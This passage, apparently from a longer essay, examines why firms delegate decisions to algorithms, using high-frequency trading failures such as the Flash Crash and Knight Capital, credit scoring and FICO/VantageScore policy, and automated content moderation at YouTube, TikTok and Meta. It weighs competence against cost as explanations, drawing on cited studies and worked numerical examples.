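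The average race was worth only about half a price step, but races made up around 20% of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races impose a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, and that a market design without them would cut what investors pay for ready buyers and sellers by 17%. Their worldwide figure of $5 billion a year is rougher because it extrapolates from one exchange. Each firm has good reason to pay for speed, even though investors would be better off if none of them did.

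### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

For 20 minutes on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American financial markets stopped producing sensible prices, as the SEC acknowledged the following month. In the official account that Beunza and Millo summarize, the trouble began when a trader at a Kansas fund assigned an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm was designed to sell faster as trading volume rose, on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency trading firms, which use algorithms to trade very rapidly, bought some of the contracts. Their increased trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The firms then reached their own risk limits and withdrew.

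So few real offers were left in the market that orders to trade at any price were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Shares in large companies traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Exchanges later canceled about 15,000 trades. People had chosen the algorithm and the size of the order, but the algorithm decided how fast to sell as the market fell.

The NYSE floor did better than other exchanges. Its software switched trading in a share to a manual auction when the price moved past a threshold, which happened about 50 times on a normal day and more than 70,000 times on May 6. Procter & Gamble fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 on the NYSE. None of the floor's trades had to be canceled, whereas Arca, the NYSE's all-electronic exchange, had cancellations, as other exchanges did. The people on the floor knew of no news to explain the fall, and one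 trader recalled that market makers had to remember that prices elsewhere were "not real".

Some of this evidence comes from the NYSE's own lawyer and executives. Slowing down trading also sends orders to other markets, where in this case they may have made prices worse. But the NYSE's share of trading rose from 21% to 26% in that half hour, so the floor's record can't be explained by a retreat from trading. At least for those few minutes, people who had time to think seem to have judged prices better than the algorithms that had replaced them.

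Knight Capital's failure two years later started with a software update. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders. The eighth still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal meant for the new code switched the old program on. Knight had also moved the function that notified the old program when an order was complete, and had never retested the program afterward.

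When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the old program began filling customers' orders and did not stop. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions build up soon after the market opened, but their monitoring screen lagged, did not show the limits and could not stop an order. Before the open, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect, so its engineers tried to repair the system while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program on those servers as well.

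Knight bore most of the cost itself, unlike an agency that leaves a claimant to pay for its mistakes, although it also moved prices for other traders. Bearing the loss did not make Knight careful enough. It had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to make live offers, and had fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could fail in similar ways.

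### Limits that work without a person

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, and it was already in force when Knight failed. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits or looks like an error or a duplicate. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

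Trading halts stop everyone, while the market access rule restrains one broker at a time. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago futures exchange's software paused trading in the S&P contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. In June 2010 American exchanges started pausing trading in individual shares for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced this with price bands around each share's recent average. If trading gets stuck at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, a five-minute pause follows. Separate halts cover the whole market. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

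With all of these controls, another algorithm responds first. People set the thresholds in advance and get a few minutes to think after a halt begins. After both failures, exchanges and brokers kept the algorithms and added limits. Cost pressure would explain this, but so would a belief that the algorithms were good on average.

### Did firms delegate because algorithms traded better?

Large investors pay for bad trades themselves, and many measured their trading costs closely. GAO found that they hired analytics firms to compare the prices they got with the market price when they decided to trade. One large money manager had a system that estimated beforehand what a trade should cost. Figures from one analytics firm show costs on NYSE shares falling from about 33 cents a share in early 2001 to about 15.5 cents two years later. Of the 23 investors GAO interviewed, 15 said their costs had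 fallen and three said they had risen. However, costs had started to fall before stocks began trading in one-cent steps, calmer markets helped, and GAO did not isolate the effect of algorithms. Some money managers did not measure their costs at all.

Hendershott and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2011) came closer to isolating the effect of algorithmic trading. In 2003 the NYSE began using software to update its displayed prices, which clerks had previously entered by hand. This helped algorithmic traders, whose programs could now receive the latest prices immediately. The exchange switched six stocks in January, more than 200 over the next two months and the rest in late May. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not on the same days, using a sample of 1,082 stocks.

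Among the largest companies, electronic messages rose by about half and the quoted margin narrowed by 0.5 basis points, roughly a tenth of its average. The results for small companies were inconclusive, perhaps because most of them switched on the same day. The NYSE also didn't choose the early shares at random, but favored busy ones whose specialists liked new technology. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that algorithms made it cheaper to trade large companies' shares. The NYSE made the change because its clerks could barely keep up and it wanted to free them for a new service, not to make trading cheaper.

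The Hybrid Market fits the competence explanation less well. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that it cut execution times from ten seconds to less than one and made prices more efficient, but widened spreads because market makers lost more to better-informed traders. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* also links the decline of the floor to higher trading costs, less cooperation and more short-lived price swings. An investor who cared mainly about speed might still have considered the change an improvement, but the automated system was not simply better at trading than the specialists.

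For a market maker, speed is part of competence, because a late price is a wrong price. But how fast is fast enough depends on rivals, so a firm may have to hand over more decisions whenever a competitor gets faster, even if its opinion of its own algorithm hasn't changed. Measured quality probably explains much of why large investors adopted execution algorithms. For exchanges and market makers, the pressure to keep up with faster rivals explains more than measured quality does.

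## Uniform, cheap decisions: credit scoring

Speed mattered less to lenders than to trading firms because loan applicants can usually wait a day or two for an answer. Lenders cared more about cost and consistency. A credit score costs much less than a loan officer's judgment, which varies from one officer to the next, and applicants with the same records get the same score. Lenders can also check a score against what borrowers later do. If any organizations gave algorithms authority because they believed the algorithms were competent, lenders are likely to be among them.

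### From an application to a cut-off

A scorecard is a table that awards points for facts about an applicant. To build one, statisticians use records of past loans to measure how strongly each fact was associated with repayment. Suppose they choose a scale on which 600 points means odds of 10 to 1 (ten borrowers repay for each one who defaults) and every 20 points doubles the odds. If borrowers with at least two years in their job had twice the repayment odds of otherwise similar borrowers, applicants with at least two years in their job get 20 extra points.

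| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points for everyone | 500 |
| Time in current job | under two years 10; two years or more 30 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none 60; one 35; more than one 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30% 45; 30% to 80% 25; over 80% 5 |

A woman who has been in her job for a year, has paid everything on time and uses half her credit limit gets 500 + 10 + 60 + 25 = 595 points. Borrowers with that score who repay outnumber those who default by about 8.4 to 1.

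To turn this prediction into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off. If it earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,000 on a default, it breaks even at repayment odds of 10 to 1. It therefore sets the cut-off at 600, and its software refuses her. With another year in her job, she would have had 615 points and got the loan. She would also have got it if the lender earned $600 on each repaid loan, because the break-even odds would be 5 to 1 and the cut-off 580. The managers decide once, for all applicants, how much risk is worth taking.

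Cut-offs of this kind are common. *Credit Constraints and Search Frictions*, a study of American car loans, found signs of them at 173 of 326 lenders. At these lenders, loan terms changed abruptly at particular values of the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States.

### From loan officers to scores

According to *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, Fair Isaac, now called FICO, introduced credit scoring in 1958. Its early scorecards were simple enough for a clerk to add up by hand.

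The law later gave lenders another reason to use scorecards. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age two years later. The act's implementing rule, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2018) quotes, requires scoring systems to be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". In practice, the lender has to use a scorecard built from records of past applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and recheck it periodically. If an applicant sues, the lender can produce the scorecard and its test results, whereas a loan officer's reasons may never have been written down. A scorecard that meets these requirements can still disadvantage a group if the facts that earn points are less common in that group.

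Credit card companies had millions of small accounts with people their staff had never met, so interviews were never practical. Some also competed on accuracy. Capital One experimented with different offers, which helped it find low-risk customers whom other companies were charging the wrong price. Its rates of late payment and bad debt fell between 1992 and 1996.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Mortgage Lending*, mortgage lenders had commonly used credit scoring for only about ten years when it was published, while other consumer lenders had used it for decades. In 1995 Freddie Mac launched Loan Prospector, the first statistical system for automated underwriting, which means assessing whether a loan is safe enough to make. Fannie Mae followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002, about two-thirds of all American home mortgages went through these programs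 or lenders' own versions, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). The earlier manual rules often ruled an applicant out for a single serious weakness, but the software could weigh that weakness against the applicant's strengths.

### When the buyer of the loan requires a score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. They bundle the mortgages into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. The lender gets its money back and can make another loan. Because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never meet the borrowers, a credit score that means the same thing whichever lender supplies it is easier for them to use than a loan officer's impression.

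Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have relied on a version of the score called Classic FICO since the late 1990s, according to the actuarial firm Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). Even when a lender underwrites a loan manually, it must use Classic FICO and meet minimum score requirements, according to Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026). Since the 2008 housing crisis, both companies have also charged fees that depend on the borrower's score and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

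A lender that thought FICO scores were crude therefore had to use them anyway, or keep its mortgages and fund them another way. Its view of the scores' accuracy mattered mainly for the loans it kept. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had more reason to care about accuracy because, as guarantors, they bear most of the loss when a borrower defaults.

### A score that counts as the decision

Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit score can itself count as a decision in European law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU judges thought that companies could otherwise get around the law by dividing the work between them. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The referring German court doubted that Germany had such a law, because its statute regulated how scores were used but not how they were produced. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa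 ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the lender's decision to refuse OQ and whether an exception covered it.

The same score may therefore be a decision at a bank with a fixed cut-off but only information at a bank that weighs it lightly. In the scorecard example, it would probably count as a decision, because the only step between the score and the refusal is comparing the score with the cut-off.

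### Scores against people

The competence explanation has stronger support in lending than in most other fields, because researchers have compared scores with human judgment and the scores have usually done better. In 2002 Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn published a comparison of Freddie Mac's software with traditional underwriting. The trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance reported their conclusion that the software was more predictive and less discriminatory. If that is right, a lender could approve more people without more defaults. However, Gates and Zorn worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result.

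Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or bad credit records. More than a third of its loans defaulted within a year. Until 2001 the company did not look at credit histories. Staff at each dealership asked applicants about their income, work and debts, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front. In June 2001 the company introduced its own scoring algorithm, which drew on credit histories to set a minimum down payment of up to $1,500 and determine how expensive a car the applicant could finance. In the first year, 50.3% of borrowers in the safest third by score repaid in full, compared with 30.5% in the riskiest third.

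Einav and colleagues compared loans from 2000 with loans from the year after the change. They sorted applicants in both periods into risk groups by income and debt to compare similar people. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, when the average loan was about $9,000. Before the change, almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car. That share fell by more than half, and the default rate among buyers fell from 70% to 62%. Profit per loan in this group rose by $1,205. Low-risk borrowers defaulted about as often as before, but the company now sold them better cars. It paid $431 more for these cars and priced them $1,125 higher, and profit per loan rose by $1,059.

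The company did not assign customers to the two methods at random, and the economy weakened between the two periods. That probably made scoring look worse than it was, since the estimated gains grew to $1,277 and $1,430 when the researchers adjusted for local conditions. More importantly, the algorithm had credit histories that the staff lacked, so the study measures the combined value of scoring and new data. Staff with the same histories might have closed some of the gap. About half of the benefit also came from selling more expensive cars, at interest rates close to 30%, to people who were already good risks, rather than from spotting bad loans.

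Scoring may also have made the dealerships more alike. The 2009 draft found little sign of this, but the version published in 2013, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, found that differences in profit between dealerships shrank. It suggests that the score made up for poor information about customers at some dealerships.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) addresses the problem of assignment with data from a later experiment. A car lender randomly assigned applications (140,000, according to the working paper) to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. They also carried higher interest rates, so fewer defaults account for only part of the extra profit. Underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones, while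 the algorithm's performance hardly changed.

Car lenders often use software to decide applications above a FICO threshold and people to decide those below it. If they delegated only on evidence of competence, they would automate the risky loans first. The cost explanation fits better, because safe, simple applications are numerous and human review adds little to them.

Lenders can have a good reason to keep human underwriters even when automation works well. Khoei (2026) proposes that people protect lenders against shocks that are missing from the algorithm's training data, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Automated underwriting of car loans did better than people in stable times, but people did better after the pandemic hit. An experiment run in a stable year may therefore overstate how much a lender should trust its software.

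### What lenders wanted from scores

Accounts from the time emphasize cost. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) reports a Fannie Mae study in which retail lenders that used automated underwriting at the point of sale said they saved about $1,300 per loan. Fannie Mae supplied the software and wanted lenders to adopt it, but it presumably advertised the benefit it expected them to care about. A lender that sells the loan keeps that saving even if the borrower later defaults. Credit Slips also begins its list of benefits with faster decisions and lower costs.

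Legal protection also mattered. Inside Mortgage Finance thought the comparison by Gates, Perry and Zorn could be pivotal in new class-action lawsuits against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The same evidence of accuracy could persuade a lender that the software worked and help defend its use in court, so it is hard to tell how much each purpose counted.

The used-car company is the clearest exception to the emphasis on cost. Its executives traced the idea of scoring to a senior colleague with a quantitative background who arrived in the late 1990s, and the company then spent several years developing and testing the system. It could probably have bought a cheaper score from a credit bureau. But experts told Einav and colleagues that a specialized model may be worth more in such a market, where nearly everyone has a bad record and the lender has to distinguish temporary trouble from persistent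 risk. The company also collected the payments itself and took the loss when a customer stopped paying, so it stood to gain financially from better predictions.

### The dispute over the price of a score

American mortgage lenders recently got a choice of credit scores for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2020 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the two companies, began looking for a successor to Classic FICO. The candidates included the newer FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company that the three large American credit bureaus created. Paul Weinstein of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, sees a possible conflict of interest because the bureaus own that company and could use their influence to promote a less accurate score.

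Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended approving only FICO 10T, but FHFA overruled them, according to documents described in National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals*. The documents came out in February 2026 with almost all the analysis blacked out, as even FICO acknowledges, so outsiders cannot tell how much more accurate the two companies thought 10T was. FHFA had originally planned to require both new scores for every loan. The National Taxpayers Union quotes FHFA as saying this would "prevent adverse selection by the industry", which means it would stop lenders from submitting whichever score made a loan look safer.

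In July 2025 FHFA changed course and announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. Its director, Bill Pulte, has complained mainly about FICO's prices, which he claimed had risen by 1,800% since 2020, as Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*. Lenders could not switch at once. In November 2025 they were still waiting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to publish the applicable fees, according to Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025). A pilot with 50 lenders began in May 2026, and all lenders gained access in September.

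The first fee tables treated a VantageScore of 720 as equivalent to a FICO score of 700, because the two models produce different numbers for similar borrowers. Pulte had this 20-point adjustment removed later that month, according to The Korea Daily's *Mortgage Credit Scoring* (2026). Since October 1, borrowers with a given score have been charged the same fee under either model. VantageScore's share of newly securitized mortgages went from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to company figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

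The model was no more accurate in October than in September. Wider access must explain some of the increase, and the change in fees probably explains some of the rest, though the two happened too close together to separate their effects. Lenders' use of the scores is more revealing. United Wholesale Mortgage, one of the largest lenders, obtains both a FICO score and a VantageScore and uses the higher one. One of its executives described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Even after the old 20-point deduction, the VantageScore would have been 46 points higher. The lender's case for VantageScore is that it helps brokers "get more loans done" (Sexton, 2026, *The big interview*).

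Choosing the higher of two credit scores makes borrowers look safer than they are, even if both models are sound. Suppose a borrower deserves a score of 700, and each model independently comes out 20 points too high or 20 points too low, with equal probability. Each model is right on average, but the higher score is 720 three times out of four and 680 otherwise, so it averages 710. The Korea Daily reports that investors in the securities worry about this bias. It also cites a Milliman analysis in which loans with a VantageScore carried interest rates up to 0.2 percentage points higher during the trial than FICO loans in similar score brackets. If that persists, borrowers could lose some of what they gain from lower fees.

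The price of the score itself seems to matter less to the choice. FICO charges lenders in its main program $10 per score, while Rocket Mortgage, which now prefers VantageScore for many of its loans, told Bolivar's publication that borrowers who saved money with it saved an average of $1,600 at closing. FICO's price increases may have influenced the regulator's decision to open the market more than lenders' decisions to switch once it opened. Some lenders still hesitate, and *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules* (Once, 2026) cites a 44-year industry veteran who expects the new score to take a long time to become standard.

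Both sides claim to have the more accurate product. VantageScore points to the larger amount of data in its model, and FICO to an analysis by Milliman in which 10T beat VantageScore 4.0 on every measure. FICO also paid for Milliman's May 2026 report on the two models. Lenders cannot yet use 10T for these loans, and FHFA is aiming for full adoption only in September 2028. For now they choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the much older Classic FICO. VantageScore may well be the better predictor, since FHFA concluded that both new models improved on the old one. But a lender that takes the higher score for each borrower would gain from having a second score even if it were the worse predictor. The used-car company paid for accuracy because it kept its loans, while a mortgage lender that sells its loans can profit from a score that is too high.

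## Volume beyond human capacity: content moderation

Large online platforms cannot have people review everything users post, whereas a lender can have someone read every loan application if it is willing to pay for the work. Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok use software to find most violations and to make a growing share of the decisions. In 2020 YouTube gave its software more authority while publicly acknowledging that it was less accurate than the staff.

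### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a photo or video, software first computes a short code from the file and looks for the same or a very similar code in a database of material the platform has already banned. This catches only copies, so a classifier, a program trained on earlier decisions, then scores how likely the post is to break a rule. The software removes posts that score above a high threshold and puts those in a middle band into a queue for a human reviewer. Posts with lower scores stay up unless a user reports them.

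Reviewers can consider context. According to YouTube, they may leave up a video that would otherwise break the rules if it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. If the uploader appeals a removal, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision looks at it again, according to Google's *Appeals*.

Platforms often publish the share of removed posts that software detected, but a person may still have decided to remove many of them. YouTube (2018) reported that machines had first detected 81% of the 7.8 million videos it removed from July to September of that year. In a more recent quarter the share was about 97%, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post to tell the user whether software detected it and whether software played a part in the decision.

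### Why nobody reads everything

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content every three months. That is at least 2 billion a day. Suppose a reviewer needs ten seconds for each piece and costs $15 an hour. Each review then costs about four cents, far less than the $5 that the warranty company paid for a clerk's decision. But reviewing 2 billion pieces would take 5.6 million hours a day. The platform would need almost 700,000 people working eight hours a day, weekends included, at a cost of $83 million a day or $30 billion a year. Nearly all the posts they reviewed would be harmless. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, the platform would pay about $42 for each violation it found.

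Video takes longer to review. Users upload more than 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, according to TechRadar's *YouTube releases data on removal of rules-breaking videos*. Watching it all at normal speed would take 90,000 people working eight hours a day, and YouTube has had about 10,000 reviewers.

For most posts, moderation software makes a decision that no person made before, because no platform ever employed people to read everything. Without the software, nobody would review a post until a user complained. In lending, by contrast, loan officers had been making the same decisions for decades. A platform can therefore prefer a classifier to no check at all, even if it thinks the classifier is much worse than a careful person.

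### Moving the threshold

Suppose 2 million of the day's 2 billion posts break a rule. A million posts score 0.95 or more, and 980,000 of those are violations. Another 500,000 score between 0.80 and 0.95, including 440,000 violations. A further 600,000 score between 0.50 and 0.80, including 390,000 violations. The other 190,000 violations are among the nearly 2 billion posts that score below 0.50. With no reviewers, the platform's results depend on the score at which it removes posts.

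| Software removes posts that score at least | Wrongful removals per day | Violations left up per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 1,020,000 |
| 0.80 | 80,000 | 580,000 |
| 0.50 | 290,000 | 190,000 |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 catches 830,000 more violations and removes 270,000 more innocent posts.

Human reviewers let the platform avoid this trade-off. If the software removes only posts that score 0.95 or more, and people correctly judge the 1.1 million posts between 0.50 and 0.95, the platform wrongly removes 20,000 posts and leaves up 190,000 violations. Reviewing the middle band takes about 380 people and costs $46,000 a day. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, but the platform can afford to review this many posts. Without reviewers, it must either leave the whole middle band up or take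 it all down.

In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided to remove less content and focus its automated scanning on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Social Media Today argued that the change reduced wrongful removals but exposed people to more harmful content. Concern about accuracy reduced the software's authority here, but Meta responded by enforcing less, which costs a platform much less than hiring more reviewers.

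### YouTube sends its reviewers home

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube's software normally flagged videos and people decided what to do with them. Reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The company therefore had a great deal of evidence about how often its software was wrong.

In March 2020 YouTube reduced staffing at its offices, and many reviewers could no longer work. YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some content without human review. It also warned that these systems might remove videos that broke no rules, and that appeals would take longer. Other companies expected similar problems, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that "we may be a little less effective in the near term" (Michigan Public, 2020).

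YouTube later said it could have limited enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Instead, it let the software remove more, knowing that nobody would check many of the removals. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that the company had decided to err on the side of protecting users, according to Tubefilter (2020).

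The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under the new arrangement. The table's removal totals for that quarter come from Tubefilter, the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and the counts of reinstated videos from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The figures for late 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. They are only roughly comparable with the 2020 figures, because YouTube revised its counts of appeals and reinstatements in June 2020.

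| Quarter | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 4 |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 50% | 14 |

YouTube's video removals nearly doubled from the first quarter of 2020 to the second, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The share of removals that software had detected rose much less, from about 90% in late 2019 to the 95% reported in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). That share alone therefore doesn't show most of the change.

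Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and people who post spam have little reason to complain, so the appeals do not show that half of the removals were mistakes. But the rate of mistaken removals was almost certainly higher than 14 in 1,000, because many people whose videos broke no rules never appeal. YouTube also gave them less reason to appeal during this period by withholding strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence in the software's decision. It normally issues a strike against the owner of a removed video and closes a channel that gets three strikes in 90 days.

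The episode is an imperfect natural experiment. YouTube removed human review and made its software remove videos more readily at the same time, so the figures don't compare people and software on the same videos. People may also have uploaded different things during lockdowns, and the new arrangement had already begun in the last weeks of the first quarter. These flaws don't weaken the evidence of what the company believed, because it predicted the extra mistakes before they happened.

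YouTube therefore delegated these decisions without believing that its software was as accurate as its reviewers. The software had been available for years, and the company's opinion of it did not improve in March 2020. YouTube relied on it more because fewer human decisions were available, as the cost explanation predicts. But because the shock was a shortage of reviewers rather than a budget cut, it doesn't show that YouTube would have accepted the same errors to save on wages. YouTube also still required a minimum of perceived competence, since it must have thought that the software's removals would do more good than harm.

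### The reviewers return

In September 2020 YouTube began bringing human reviewers back. Mohan told the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the extra removals had broken no rules, according to *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). He wanted trained people to recheck flagged videos, especially those involving hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

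YouTube's return to human reviewers is evidence for the competence explanation. The software was already running without them, and YouTube mainly gained better decisions by using them again. A company that cared only about cost could have treated the spring as a successful trial and ended the reviewers' contracts. The cost explanation can explain part of the return, because the shortage of reviewers was easing. It explains less well why YouTube emphasized the subjects on which it trusted its software least.

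The restoration was only partial at first, and YouTube said it was sending returning reviewers to "the highest impact areas". Removals also remained higher than before the pandemic, at 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2021, according to YouTube. In a later quarter with 9.1 million removals, according to Google's transparency report, creators appealed 369,398 of them and YouTube reinstated 46,372 videos. Only 13% of appeals succeeded, about half the rate of early 2020. The drop could reflect better software, more human review before removal, or more hopeless appeals.

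### TikTok and Meta replace moderators

The cuts of 2024 to 2026 were different because the companies chose them. In October 2024 TikTok planned large job cuts among its British moderators, saying that automated technology now removed 80% of the content that broke its rules, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). SpaceDaily reported that the figure was over 85% when TikTok proposed further British cuts in August 2025. TikTok also planned to cut 150 jobs in Berlin, nearly 40% of its German workforce, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok’s AI Moderation Gamble Faces German Union Resistance*.

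TikTok said it wanted to concentrate its operations in fewer places and use advances in technology, including large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It also said that AI reduced the amount of distressing material its moderators had to see. The percentages measure how much the software removes, not how often it is right. Not all of the work went to software, since TikTok planned to move the affected employees' work to other locations. A British union, the CWU, said that the company's AI depended on exploited moderators in the Global South. To the extent that TikTok moved decisions from London to cheaper workers elsewhere, it was cutting costs without delegating those decisions to an algorithm.

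Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers. By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applies the 90% to staff instead of review requests, a much larger claim.

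Meta says it is making the change to improve quality. The Financial Times' sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's enormous investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denies this. The timing gives some support to the sources' account. Days before the March announcement, Reuters reported that Meta planned to lay off 20% or more of its workforce, as RTÉ noted. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including some in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

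### Are the new models better than contract reviewers?

Meta's stated policy is what the competence explanation would predict. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only when it consistently does better than current methods. In the company's tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. On adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as the review teams and reduced the error rate by over 60%.

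If these results are right and Meta found more violations with fewer mistakes, its system must be better at telling violations from permitted posts, because moving a threshold would have made one kind of error rarer and the other more common. It's plausible that current models are better at this than older classifiers, which often failed on satire and new slang, and than contractors, who will miss things when they have seconds for each post.

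Meta's other published results are less informative because they don't show whether people or models would judge the same post better. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and another helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Meta also says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Many of the added languages probably had very little review before, so the models could be an improvement there even if they are mediocre.

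The evidence on the other side comes mostly from employees. Some at Meta say the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. They also say Meta lacks adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputes. TikTok workers in Berlin pointed to harmless videos its AI had flagged and violations it had missed. People whose jobs are at risk have a reason to notice such failures, and Meta has a reason to publish its best results. Individual examples also cannot establish an error rate, and human reviewers would make many mistakes too.

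Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A model that imitates these careful second decisions may well be more accurate than a hurried first review without being more accurate than the reviewers who decided the appeals. It will also need new examples as slang, scams and political events change. In 2020, YouTube described human review as necessary both for training its software and for checking it. A platform that cuts its review teams too far may be unable to tell when its models get worse.

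Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model do not apply to another, so under Meta's policy Muse Spark would have to pass the same comparison first. If Meta switched mainly to save money or to use its own product, it might accept a model that was merely good enough.

### What the reported error rates measure

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people posted. Its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Global Dating Insights. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* cites the same report's count of more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which is over 570,000 a day. The error rate is below one in a thousand as a share of everything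 posted, and around one in ten as a share of everything removed. YouTube's figure for the spring of 2020 can similarly be given as 1.4% of removals or 50% of appeals.

These figures combine decisions by people and software, so they cannot show which is more accurate. The Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, with the largest reporting twice a year. But platforms can estimate errors either from successful appeals or by rechecking a random sample. Counting successful appeals misses every mistake that nobody contests, so a low error rate may mean only that few people appealed. Neither method reveals much about violations the software never flagged, unless the platform also samples the posts it left up.

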